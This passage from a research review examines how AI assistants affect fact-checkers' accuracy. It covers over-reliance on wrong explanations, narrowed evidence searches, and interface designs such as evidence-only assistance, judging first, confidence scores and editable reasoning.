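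The study's design probably made the explanations more misleading than they had to be. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it was or wasn't correct, but they had instructed the model to justify the answer it was given, though it sometimes disputed the answer anyway. Participants also couldn't open the article to check. A commercial assistant asked to look for mistakes might do better, but one asked "Is this right because...?" could also justify a wrong answer.

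### A friendlier chatbot

The way a chatbot talks can affect trust even when the information is equally false. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a prepared list and received misinformation in either a conversational or a plainer style. People found the conversational version more credible, and it made them less likely to think of the chatbot as a mere machine, incapable of subjective judgement.

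The misinformation included extreme claims, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer, according to *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), an article from Penn State University. The experiment also tested three ways of prompting people to verify the reply: a warning icon, an optional button and a button they had to click to continue. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and nearly half of those given the optional button clicked it.

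The study measured how credible people found the information but did not have them decide whether it was true. Every reply was false, so any increase in suspicion looked like an improvement. People who clicked the button might have become just as suspicious of a correct reply, in which case it would have replaced over-reliance with under-reliance. Still, the effect of style is a problem for fact-checkers because a developer can make a chatbot friendlier without making it more accurate. A professional would presumably reject the ginger claim at once, but she would be less able to spot an error on a subject she didn't know, which is also when she is most likely to ask a chatbot.

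### Do these results apply to professional fact-checkers?

Professionals probably follow wrong advice less often than crowdworkers do. They know more, can usually check other sources, and have editors and a reputation to protect. Irons and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were not deeply invested in the result and that professionals might be less inclined to accept an LLM's explanation. The journalists in Schmitt's experiment fit this expectation.

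However, expertise protects people best on subjects they know, and fact-checkers constantly deal with new ones. Skilled people also have more correct answers that a wrong assistant could lead them to change. Someone who would judge nine of ten claims correctly without help could be misled into changing all nine answers, while someone who is guessing would have only about five correct answers to change.

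The type of claim also matters. Most of these experiments asked whether something was true or false, which leaves out claims that are accurate but misleading. *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026) observed people checking data-driven articles with an automatic checker. The tool was right on 44 of 45 verdicts about sound claims but only 12 of 29 about misleading ones. It passed most of the misleading claims as verified. Its users did little better on these, getting 15 of 29 right. Misleading claims are harder to judge with or without a tool, so this doesn't prove that the tool caused any of the users' errors. But a fact-checker who had learned to trust the tool on sound claims would be badly prepared for misleading ones.

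In that study, participants with strong data skills, including AI and data professionals, deliberately minimized their use of AI. One participant stopped using the checker after it gave a wrong verdict early on. An early error like this can protect people, but only if they notice it.

Editorial review may catch some AI errors that the person using the tool misses. In *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025), two professional journalists used AI to turn articles into video scripts. The AI introduced four of the six major errors in their work and five of the eight minor ones, and the journalists missed them all before filming. When an editor later asked one of them about the strange phrase "training railings", the journalist answered, "The AI said it; I thought it was a thing". These results come from only two people and mostly involve faults of style and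 content, so they don't show how often fact-checkers miss factual errors. The phrase was also odd enough for an editor to spot by reading the script, whereas a plausible but wrong unemployment figure would not be.

Deadlines probably make people more likely to follow an AI assistant when it is wrong, although the crowdworkers in Si and colleagues' study believed wrong explanations even with no time limit. They spent only about a minute on each claim. A fact-checker with a day to work on a claim is much more likely to catch the assistant's mistakes than one who has to answer 30 readers' questions in a morning, but an assistant appeals most to the busier one.

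Using a tool for a long time could also weaken the skills needed to overrule it. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), 67 people judged news headlines and pictures over a month, discussing them with an AI. Their accuracy rose by an average of 21% during the assisted sessions, but by the fourth week their unassisted performance on new items had fallen by 15.3%. Professionals who still do much of their checking by hand get practice that these participants may not have had, so the risk would be greater for those who leave most of it to a tool.

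Professionals may also get wrong advice much less often than people in experiments do. The AI was wrong on 22% of the claims in Si's study, 25% of the stories in Schmitt's and about 30% of the answers in Irons's. A good current tool may be wrong far less often on routine claims, so people may also check it less. Suppose a tool is wrong on 3% of 1,000 claims and a fact-checker follows it 95% of the time when it is wrong. She would repeat about 29 of its 30 mistakes. If the tool were wrong on 22% of the claims and she followed it 65% of the time when it was wrong, she would repeat 143 of its 220 mistakes. The more accurate tool would leave far fewer errors in print, even though she would catch a smaller share of its mistakes.

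## Does an AI assistant narrow the evidence a fact-checker looks for?

An AI assistant probably narrows the evidence a fact-checker looks for in some cases, but no published study appears to have measured how often this happens to professionals. The relevant experiments with AI all used lay people. Participants asked an LLM more one-sided questions than they typed into a search engine, opened fewer documents when they had an explanation to read, and had fewer follow-up questions when an answer came with reasons. Researchers who watched professionals search without AI found habits that should protect them to some extent. An assistant can also find sources that a person would have missed.

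### Following one claim

Fact-checkers can miss evidence when the assistant words the search, picks sources, or summarises them around a single verdict. They can also miss it when the assistant's finished answer leads them to think there is nothing left to look for. An invented example shows all four problems.

Suppose a minister says that crime has fallen by a fifth since the government took office. "Crime" could mean the offences that police record or those that people experience. The official police bulletin shows that recorded offences fell by exactly a fifth, from 500,000 to 400,000 a year. A fact-checker pastes the claim into an AI assistant and asks whether it is true.

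The assistant searches for "recorded crime down 20% police statistics". The search finds the bulletin but misses the national household survey, because the survey's pages never use the phrase "recorded crime". That survey, in which people report whether they have been victims of crime, shows no change.

The assistant reads the ten highest-ranked pages, six of which are news articles repeating the minister's figure. An auditor's report explains that police have stopped recording about 30,000 minor thefts a year, but the assistant doesn't open it because it ranks 34th.

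The summary then supports a verdict of "mostly true". The assistant retrieved a footnote in the bulletin explaining that the total excludes online fraud, but the summary leaves it out. Fraud rose from 100,000 to 150,000 cases.

The AI assistant's answer is clear and includes several working links, so the fact-checker starts writing. If she had still been unsure, she would have phoned the statistics office and learned that one police force, with about 40,000 offences, had not yet sent in last year's figures.

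| Step | Evidence that drops out | Change in crime with this and the rows above included |
|---|---|---|
| None | None (police bulletin only) | Down 20% |
| Picking sources | Auditor's report on unrecorded thefts | Down 14% |
| Summarising | Footnote on online fraud | Down 3% |
| Stopping | Phone call about the missing force | Up 3% |
| Wording the search | Household survey | No change, on a separate measure |

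Every number in the assistant's answer is accurate. If the fact-checker followed the usual advice and opened every link, she could find the footnote, but she would still not learn about the survey, the auditor's report or the missing police force.

### How the wording of a search affects the answer

People tend to search for what they already believe, usually without meaning to. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 participants, mostly recruited online. In one, 768 people gave their views on topics such as caffeine, crime rates and nuclear energy, and wrote what they would type into Google to learn more. Depending on the topic, 9–34% of the search terms leaned one way. They tended to lean towards the person's own view, although the correlations were weak (0.13 to 0.24). In another study, 713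 people each chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. The correlation was 0.34, yet only 8% said they had worded the search to confirm what they believed.

The researchers then assigned search terms at random. People told to search Google for "Nuclear energy is good" ended up 1.39 standard deviations more favourable to it than people told to search for "Nuclear energy is bad". This was the largest gap among the six topics, and the smallest was 0.29, for crime rates. When other participants read ChatGPT's answers to opposite queries, the gaps were about 0.5 for gas prices, crime rates and nuclear energy, even though the answers included the opposing view.

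Few people's own searches differ as much as these assigned ones, so the effect in ordinary use is smaller. In a study of 751 people, some searched for information about caffeine in their own words and others used the balanced phrase "caffeine health benefits and risks". A one-point difference in belief before the search went with a difference afterwards of 0.64 points among those using their own words and 0.55 among those using the balanced phrase, so people's own wording made them hold on to their views only a little more. Among 130 people, those asked to search a second time stayed at least as close to their original beliefs as those who had searched once.

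A chatbot may lead people to ask more one-sided questions than a search engine does. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, asked 115 people in the United States to research a controversial topic, such as whether the government should provide universal health care, and write a short essay. Participants used a conventional search engine, a GPT-4 chatbot, or the same chatbot with references. For each topic, all three systems drew on the same 47 documents, of which 18 supported the proposal, 20 opposed it and nine were neutral. The researchers measured how one-sided people's questions were as the share that agreed with their existing view minus the share that went against it. They scored the essays the same way, sentence by sentence.

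| | Search engine | Chatbot | Chatbot with references |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sidedness of questions | 1.5% | 15.0% | 16.2% |
| One-sidedness of essays | 35.4% | 34.8% | 34.8% |
| How much more they agreed with a new article on their own side (5-point scale) | 0.80 | 1.79 | 1.89 |

Participants asked the chatbots about 3.5 questions each, so the difference is roughly one extra one-sided question for every two people. This difference may arise because people type keywords into a search engine but write full sentences to a chatbot. For example, "What are the benefits of funding sanctuary cities?" leans toward one side, unlike the keywords "sanctuary cities funding".

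The essays were no more one-sided with the chatbots, perhaps because the collection was balanced and the researchers had instructed GPT-4 to be neutral. An assistant that searches the open web may have neither safeguard. In a second experiment with 213 people, Sharma and colleagues gave some participants a chatbot that shared their opinion, which made their questions even more one-sided.

Fact-checkers often start with a suspicion that a claim is false, so they may also ask one-sided questions. That would fit the complaint from Ukrainian fact-checkers that chatbots favour sources confirming the user's hypothesis, but nobody has counted how often this happens to them. Both sets of experiments looked at the words people typed, but many assistants now write several searches from a single question. A fact-checker who doesn't see those searches can't notice if they all left out a word such as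 "survey".

### Which sources reach the screen

Search engines were influencing journalists' choice of sources long before LLMs. Schlichtkrull and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Machill and Beiler, which found signs of bias in published journalism caused by over-reliance on search rankings. This is one of the few findings on the subject that concern professionals' work. An assistant could make the problem worse because it shows less of what it rejected. A journalist who opens one of ten search results still sees the titles of the other nine, whereas an assistant's answer with three links shows her only those three sources.

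Selecting passages from even a single document can leave out information a person needs. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, lay people checked an AI's answers using a full wildlife article, three passages from it, or an LLM explanation. Those given the passages leaned slightly towards relying too little on the AI's answers.

The software chose the three passages that shared the most words with the AI's answer, whether or not that answer was correct. A passage that would have exposed a mistake in the answer could therefore rank low because it used different words. This mattered little for simple facts, such as a study's location, on which people were about equally accurate with any kind of help. For answers that drew on several parts of the article, such as the threats to an animal, people with the full article were more accurate than people with the explanation. They also scored higher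 than people with the passages, but that difference could be due to chance.

Most claims that fact-checkers investigate are more like the list of threats than the location. Irons and colleagues speculate that people preferred to reject the answer when the passages were insufficient. Wrongly rejecting an answer would do a fact-checker less harm than wrongly accepting one, because she would go back to look for more evidence. She has less reason to go back when she has an explanation. Participants with an explanation averaged 25 seconds per correct judgement, compared with 33 seconds for those with the passages and 46 for those with the article. They also trusted the AI more, rating it 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.3 with the passages and 4.1 with the article.

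### When people stop looking

Most people don't open the sources that a chatbot cites. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 American adults eight obscure factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional AI called Theta, and half of its answers were wrong. Some answers were a single sentence, while others added an explanation, three links, or both. The researchers asked participants not to search elsewhere.

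When there were links, participants opened at least one in only 22–28% of cases. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened any, while 45 opened at least one every time. Explanations made little difference. People opened a link in about 28% of cases without an explanation and 22–25% with one, and the gap could be due to chance.

Explanations had a much larger effect on whether people wanted to know more. After each answer, participants could write a follow-up question or say they were satisfied.

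| What came with Theta's answer | Wrote a follow-up when Theta was right | Wrote a follow-up when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71% | 65% |
| Links | 34% | 47% |
| Explanation | 28% | 28% |
| Explanation and links | 13% | 26% |

Some of this drop is reasonable, because people given only an answer may ask why, and an explanation tells them. But people who saw only an explanation were just as likely to be satisfied with a wrong answer as with a right one. The links also seem to have reassured people who didn't read them. When Theta was right, adding links cut follow-up questions by 37 percentage points, although people opened a link in only 28% of those cases. The measure is artificial, since participants never received replies to their questions, but it is the most direct evidence that an answer can make people feel they have finished searching.

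Encouraging people to ask follow-up questions may not be enough. In a smaller study in the same paper, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT, then tried again with examples of useful follow-up prompts, such as a request for sources. Their final answer stayed the same in 44 of 47 cases. As with the second Google search in the caffeine study, people can search longer without finding anything that changes their minds.

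### When the evidence is one click away

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) found that people read much more when the evidence is on the same screen. Their study, *Show me the evidence*, tested 208 crowdworkers from six English-speaking countries.

Each participant assessed eight claims from professional fact-checking websites, such as the claim that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without generating as much energy as it took to build. The screen showed an AI's verdict, how certain it was, and two boxes that opened to show the documents it had used. The AI was right on half of the claims, and its certainty was above 50% on half and below 50% on the rest. A third of participants also saw an explanation of the verdict, another third saw an explanation of the AI's certainty, and the rest saw a sentence that only restated the verdict and the percentage. Participants then chose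 between "Use AI prediction" and "Do more research", and ticked the kinds of information they had used.

| | No explanation | Explanation of the verdict | Explanation of the certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened all the documents | 83% | 57% | 55% |
| Said they used the evidence | 68% | 71% | 65% |
| Said they used the explanation | 34% | 61% | 59% |
| Used the AI's prediction when it was right | 73% | 76% | 71% |
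| Used the AI's prediction when it was wrong | 36% | 39% | 32% |

Participants said they had used the evidence in 68% of their decisions, more often than anything else on the screen. They said they had used the explanation in 52%, the AI's verdict in 41% and its certainty in 31%. Only three of the 208 participants never opened a document.

People given an explanation were much less likely to open all the evidence, yet they said they had used the evidence about as often as everyone else. Someone who read only one of two documents could still accurately say they had used evidence. They may also have counted the quotations in the explanation. Fact-checkers could therefore say in a survey that they still look at the evidence even if they read much less of it than before.

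In this experiment, reading less did no measurable harm. The three groups used the AI's wrong predictions about equally often, and the small differences could be due to chance. Warren and colleagues suggest that the explanations made mistakes easier to notice because they quoted the documents and described how each passage affected the verdict. Some participants reported spotting errors in the AI's logic this way. But each claim had only two documents, so an explanation could cover most of what mattered. A fact-checker with forty documents would have to trust the assistant's choice of which ones to quote.

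Participants who trusted the AI more also said they used the evidence less often, though the correlation was weak (−0.29). The correlation of 0.425 quoted earlier from *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* comes from the same experiment and is between participants' trust in the AI and their use of its predictions.

The researchers think their results differed from Kim's partly because opening a document on the same screen is more convenient than following a link. They also note that a fact-checking task may have seemed more important than a quiz, although they cite another experiment in which people opened links only about 7% of the time even for health questions. The experiments differed in too many ways to separate these explanations.

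The experiment also could not show what people would have looked for on their own. Participants who pressed the "Do more research" button simply gave a reason and moved on to the next claim. The researchers limited participants to five minutes per claim, partly to discourage outside searches, and told them to consider only the information provided. They also removed source names so that familiarity would not sway anyone. Participants often complained about this, and some tried to guess a document's source from its format and language. Others gave more credit to documents containing statistics, without knowing who had produced the numbers.

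### How fact-checkers search without AI

The source's name is one of the first things a professional fact-checker investigates. Wineburg and McGrew (2017) observed ten professional fact-checkers, ten historians with doctorates and 25 Stanford undergraduates thinking aloud as they evaluated live websites on subjects such as bullying and the minimum wage.

According to *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise*, the published version of the study, historians and students often stayed on a website to judge it and were misled by features that are easy to fake, such as official-looking logos. The fact-checkers scanned the page, then opened new tabs to find out what others said about its publisher. Wineburg and McGrew call this lateral reading. An article in the education magazine Kappan adds that the fact-checkers read the original page closely only after looking at other sites.

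The fact-checkers also spent longer than the other groups looking through the search results before deciding which to open. Digital Promise, an education non-profit, calls this "click restraint" in its summary of the study. The fact-checkers were also the most accurate in assessing the integrity of sources.

These habits suggest that fact-checkers would leave an AI assistant's answer as quickly as they leave an unfamiliar website. Fact-checkers who told interviewers that they open every link and distrust secondary reports presumably would. But the study predates current chatbots and involved only ten fact-checkers, from prestigious American news organisations. They were judging websites, which is only part of checking a claim. Nobody appears to have repeated the study with an AI assistant.

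An assistant could also make the habits harder to practise. Click restraint requires a list of results, but an assistant may provide only the sources it chose. Lateral reading requires leaving the page to see what independent sources say. If a fact-checker asks the assistant whether one of its sources is reliable, she gets a second answer from the same system, possibly drawn from the same search. In the crime example, she might well find the auditor's report if she opened a new tab and searched for criticism of police statistics.

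Checking an answer is also a narrower task than looking for evidence. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, 22 lay people used an automatic checker, a chatbot, tables and charts to examine claims in an article. Some began with the AI and confirmed its answer by hand, some did the reverse, and others used both in parallel. They relied mainly on charts to check the AI's conclusions, which worked because the study supplied the dataset behind the article. A fact-checker who confirms the assistant's 20% against the police bulletin still has to ask whether the bulletin is the right source.

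### When an assistant widens the search

The crime example compares the assistant with an ideal investigation, but a fact-checker on deadline may do no better than the assistant if she works alone. She might type the minister's words into Google, read the bulletin and stop there. An assistant that ran twenty searches in a minute, including one for criticism of the figures, could find both the auditor's report and the household survey.

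An assistant can also search material that a fact-checker can't read or has no time to read. Claim-matching software, for example, can link a post to a fact-check in another language, which someone who knew only one of the languages would rarely find. Some fact-checkers have reported similar benefits, including the Polish director who searches large files with ChatGPT and the staff of Check4Facts, who run their tool last. These are individual accounts, and nobody has counted how often an assistant adds a source that changes a verdict.

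Developers can also instruct a chatbot to give broader answers. Leung and Urminsky had 793 people ask a chatbot how age affects mental abilities. One version was designed to give the most relevant answer and the other a balanced answer with several perspectives, both in about 250 words. People who received the broader answer had a more positive view of ageing afterwards than those who received the narrow one, and the two groups rated their answers about equally useful and relevant.

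The experiment measured changes in belief, so it doesn't show whether the broader answers made people more accurate. A chatbot told to give pros and cons might also present the two sides as balanced when nearly all the evidence points one way. Changing the instructions for the answer doesn't necessarily change the search either. The new instructions might bring the footnote about fraud back into the answer, but the assistant would still have to open the auditor's report before it could mention that report.

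Finding more sources helps only if someone reads them. Suppose a fact-checker working alone finds and reads four relevant documents, while an assistant lists eight. If she opens a quarter of those eight, she reads two, half as many as before. She would have to open more than half to read more than she did alone. But for documents in a language she doesn't know, opening even one would be an improvement.

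## Which forms of assistance help without misleading the checker?

Search results and quoted passages without a verdict have the best record with lay people, but in the largest experiment they stopped helping once people had practised. Having people record their own judgement before they see the AI's also protects against wrong advice, though they may then ignore some good advice. Confidence scores, disclaimers and reminders of responsibility have had mixed results. No published study appears to have measured whether any of these methods makes professional fact-checkers more accurate.

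### Sending the AI's uncertain cases to people

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Rishub Jain, Sophie Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether people could improve the fact-checking of an AI that already checked facts better than they did. They used 1,918 sentences that Google's Gemini chatbot had written in reply to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three specially trained raters labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority label as correct.

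The AI was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict. They also calculated a confidence score:

confidence = runs that gave the most common verdict ÷ all usable runs

For example, if 20 of 33 usable runs returned "accurate" for a sentence, the verdict was "accurate" and the confidence was 0.61. With two possible verdicts, the confidence can't fall below 0.5.

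The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. The researchers recruited 475 people through Prolific, a website that supplies study participants, without selecting them for fact-checking skill. Working alone with a web browser, they were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, its accuracy was only 60.5%, while a majority vote of the raters was right on 71.3%. Letting people decide those 280 and the AI decide the other 1,638 raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When the people judging the low-confidence sentences had evidence-only assistance, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

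This is complementarity, although part of the last gain probably came from practice. The 89.3% figure is based on first-round ratings, whereas the researchers opened the evidence-only round to everyone who had taken part before. In a later round with practised raters, the same arrangement scored 90.3% without assistance and 90.5% with evidence.

The arrangement also relied on several people judging each sentence. With one person per sentence, accuracy would be about 88.7% without help and 89.6% with evidence, based on how accurate individual raters were in a separate comparison. The researchers chose the 0.62 cut-off using the same sentences on which they reported the results, so accuracy on new sentences may be slightly lower.

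When people judge only the cases the AI is unsure about, they can't catch its confident mistakes. The reported figures imply that the AI made about 125 mistakes on the 1,638 sentences that no person judged, or three-quarters of the roughly 167 mistakes left in the version that scored 91.3%. A newsroom that divided its work this way would also need to check a sample of the high-confidence cases.

### Ten ways to present the same research

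The researchers tested which kind of help worked best on the low-confidence sentences by comparing ten separate groups of about 72 people each. One group had no help. Eight groups saw different selections from the AI's output, which could include search results, quoted evidence, reasoning, verdicts and a confidence score. The last group saw a "debate" between two full outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. Software had confirmed that every quotation matched its source word for word, and the researchers warned all the assisted groups that the AI's output could be misleading.

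| What people saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong | Accuracy on all 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results | No significant change | No significant change | 68.7% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |
| Two opposed arguments | No significant change | No significant change | 64.9% |

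The 45% is an estimate based on the other figures in its row and the AI's 60.5% accuracy on these sentences. People who saw reasoning and verdicts gained about 15 percentage points in accuracy when the AI was right and lost about 16 when it was wrong. Adding the confidence score gave a similar pattern, with 84% accuracy when the AI was right and another significant loss when it was wrong. Showing only the evidence gave a smaller gain of eight points but did no measurable harm when the AI was wrong.

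The two opposed arguments avoided over-reliance, as explanations for and against a claim did in Si's experiment, but they didn't help people when the AI was right. People may have ignored the arguments, which together were twice as long as the next longest form of help. The researchers also had not trained the AI to argue both sides.

The evidence that reasoning with verdicts misleads people is stronger than the evidence that quotations help. Evidence-only assistance was the only one of the nine kinds of help that significantly improved overall accuracy (p = 0.023). Even if none of the nine had any effect, the chance of at least one result this strong could be as high as one in five. The lead of evidence-only assistance over reasoning with verdicts, 73.3% to 69.8%, could also be due to chance. The harm from wrong reasoning and verdicts was much clearer (p < 0.001).

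Jain and colleagues also note as a limitation that they counted the AI as wrong whenever its final verdict was wrong, even if it had found good evidence. If the AI quotes a page that dates a bridge to 1932 but labels the sentence "The bridge opened in 1923" as accurate, someone who sees only the quotation will probably get the answer right. The 64.0% therefore doesn't measure how well people do when the quotations are misleading or incomplete. In the invented crime example, evidence-only assistance could still have shown the police bulletin and left out the household survey.

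### Practice removed the benefit

Jain and colleagues later repeated four of the conditions with the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice at checking facts. Their unassisted accuracy on all 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the low-confidence sentences, their accuracy was 74.1% without help and fell to 70.0% when they saw the AI's full output, including its confidence score. Showing them only the evidence, or the full output without the confidence score, made no significant difference.

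The raters had probably become better at finding the evidence themselves, so the quotations no longer added much. Bad reasoning could still mislead them. Professional fact-checkers are presumably more like these practised raters than like beginners. If so, evidence-only assistance may not make them more accurate on simple factual sentences they can look up easily. It could still help them search a large archive or sources in a language they don't read, but this experiment didn't test those uses.

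Assistance might not save checkers time either. In the comparison of ten groups, every kind of help made people slower, and search results on their own slowed them most. The researchers suggest that people read the results carefully when they had no other help.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Another way to limit over-reliance is to have people record their own judgement before they see the AI's. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested this on 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university. Each read classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. In one scenario, a pupil rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading AI advice took the silence as a sign of low engagement and recommended calling on pupils at random.

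One group judged each scenario before seeing the advice, another saw the advice first, and a third had no AI. Both AI groups received six good and six misleading recommendations, which Yan drafted with GPT-4 and then edited. When the advice was misleading, the odds of choosing both the right plan and the right reason were 1.91 times as high for people who judged first as for those who saw the advice first. Their odds of copying the advice in full were 60% lower.

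When the advice was good, people who judged first had 18% lower odds of a right answer. That difference could be due to chance, but the data are compatible with anything from 40% lower odds to 13% higher, so Yan doesn't claim that judging first is harmless when the advice is good. It might do harm because someone who has committed to an answer may be slower to give it up.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, found a similar benefit from judging first among lay people in Spain. In their first experiment, 150 participants read witness statements and judged how likely each of three defendants was to be guilty. A supposed AI system gave assessments that matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. Across the two experiments, wrong assessments reduced participants' accuracy, particularly when they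 saw the assessments before judging.

The interface imitated RisCanvi, a Catalan system that estimates whether prisoners will reoffend and asks officials to confirm or modify its assessment. According to research cited by Agudo and colleagues, officials disagree with the system only 3.2% of the time. That figure doesn't show how often they should disagree, but an official who only confirms or modifies an assessment never has to record an independent view.

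Agudo and colleagues also describe an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people identified which ingredient in a meal had the most carbohydrate. When the AI was wrong, people who had answered before seeing its answer did better than those who saw it first, although they still over-relied on it somewhat. These experiments used very different tasks, which makes their shared result more convincing, but none involved searching for evidence. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, which reports a set of face-matching experiments, calls the earlier evidence for deciding first "preliminary" and recommends testing it in other fields.

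Even without new software, fact-checkers can form their own judgment before seeing a tool's output. Check4Facts already does this by running its tool last. A journalist could also write down whether a video looks genuine, and why, before opening a detector.

Other prompts to think harder may not work as well. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested two kinds of prompts about an AI's plans for writing tasks, one about assumptions and the other posing "what if" questions. After adjustment for differences between participants and tasks, average accuracy was lower with the assumptions prompts, alone or combined with the other kind, than with no prompts. This difference doesn't establish that the prompts did harm, but it is a reason to test a prompt before adding it to every check.

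### Stating uncertainty

Confidence scores did little to protect people in the DeepMind experiment. All 280 low-confidence sentences had scores of 0.62 or below, not far above a coin toss, and the researchers had explained that the score could be read as the likelihood that the AI's rating was right. Yet when the AI was wrong, people who saw its verdict and confidence score still did significantly worse than people without help. Those who saw only the verdict did not do significantly worse, though this doesn't prove that adding the score caused the harm.

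The same scores were useful for deciding which sentences to send to people. The researchers could apply a cut-off to all 1,918 sentences and measure the result, whereas each rater had to decide what a number such as 60% meant for one sentence. A newsroom might benefit more from using confidence scores to assign work than from showing them to checkers. Explaining the AI's uncertainty in words didn't measurably reduce reliance on wrong predictions in Warren's experiment either.

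*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three other ways of presenting an LLM's advice. In the study, 400 people answered two difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. After each answer, they saw advice from GPT-4o that might be right or wrong, and answered again. One group saw the ordinary advice. The others saw a disclaimer, highlighting on words the model was uncertain about, or guidance that left them to work out the answer.

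The changes reduced over-reliance, but mostly by making people rely less on all advice, including good advice. Only the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance, and only on the logic questions. Highlighting had the least effect and made people view the advice less favourably. One problem is that uncertainty about the next word can occur without uncertainty about the fact. In a sentence about unemployment, a model might give "fell" and "dropped" similar probabilities, and the highlighting would draw attention to a word choice that doesn't affect the claim.

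Guidance without a direct answer made people better at keeping their own right answers on both tasks, but they took significantly longer. Over-reliance persisted even though everyone in this experiment had judged first, so a first judgement isn't enough to remove it. People often became more confident after wrongly following or rejecting the advice, so a fact-checker's confidence may be a poor guide to which claims need a second look.

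### Making people answer for accuracy

Fact-checkers are already accountable to editors and readers, so it matters whether accountability reduces automation bias. In the cockpit research by Mosier and colleagues, telling professional pilots that they would be accountable did not significantly change their performance. But *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reported less bias among people who felt accountable. Such people may already be more careful, so making others accountable wouldn't necessarily have the same effect.

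*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* gives a more encouraging result. In this experiment, 52 students used an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time to identify targets in a simulated combat task. The less reliable aid led to more mistakes, except among students whom the researchers had made accountable.

Warning people that a tool can make errors may improve their checking more than telling them they are responsible for the decision. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), people chose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Those who read that the system could make errors checked its recommendations more thoroughly, but those who read that they were responsible did not. More thorough checking was associated with better choices. However, Skitka's students also knew that their aid could be wrong,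 and they still followed most of its wrong instructions. Role-play training might make such warnings more concrete, but its effect is still unknown.

Paying for accuracy didn't eliminate over-reliance on AI in the DeepMind study. The researchers offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their judgements right. Among raters without AI help, the bonus raised accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1% on the sentences the AI had got wrong, so they probably did try harder. But raters who were offered the bonus and saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did much worse on those sentences than unassisted raters offered the same bonus. Earlier research by Vasconcelos and colleagues found that larger rewards reduced over-reliance, so the effect may depend on the task.

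People may feel more accountable at work than researchers can make them feel in an hour-long study. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that automation bias was much weaker or absent in studies where experts did tasks that resembled their real work. The survey suggests that participants in many other studies had no incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly. Experts also know more than crowdworkers, though, so these studies can't show how much of the difference comes from accountability. An editor's request to see the evidence for and against a verdict probably helps a fact-checker more than a reminder that her name is on the article, because the request gives her something specific to do.

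### Editing the AI's reasoning

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a trial with 2,784 people in which participants were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra effort. A fact-checking tool that made corrections easier could therefore reduce over-reliance.

*CO-FACTCHECKER* (Sahnan, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that lets a fact-checker change the AI's reasoning through written feedback. The system searches for evidence, then writes out its reasoning, a verdict and a short explanation. The fact-checker might respond that one source is a parody site and that the reasoning confuses a ban on some guns with a ban on all guns. A second model, the editor, can then delete a step, rewrite it or add guidance based on this feedback. The first model continues from the edited reasoning and produces a new verdict.

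In an ordinary chat, the original mistake stays in the conversation above the correction and may continue to influence the model. The researchers express the difference mathematically. Let R be the lowest expected error the model can achieve once the mistaken step is gone, and let β be the extra error that step causes while it remains. Then:

lowest error through chat ≥ R + β > R ≥ lowest error through editing

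The argument assumes that β is greater than zero, meaning that a mistake left in the model's context still has some effect on its output. If so, no amount of further explanation in the chat can fully remove that effect. The proof doesn't show how large β is for a particular model, or whether the editor will make the right change.

The researchers tested this on 987 claims from four fact-checking websites and 172 claims from Snopes that were neither wholly true nor wholly false. For these tests, they replaced the fact-checker with another LLM that could read the published fact-check. They scored verdicts with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines precision (how often a label is right when the system uses it) with recall (the share of claims deserving the label that receive it).

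| | Four websites | Mixed claims from Snopes |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Feedback through chat | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Feedback through editing | 0.28 | 0.32 |

Editing clearly beat the AI alone, but its four-point lead over chat could be due to chance in both sets. The lead also shrank to about two points in several tests with larger models, so it may matter less as models get better at following corrections. Even the best scores were low, partly because the system had to choose between similar labels such as "mostly false" and "mixture".

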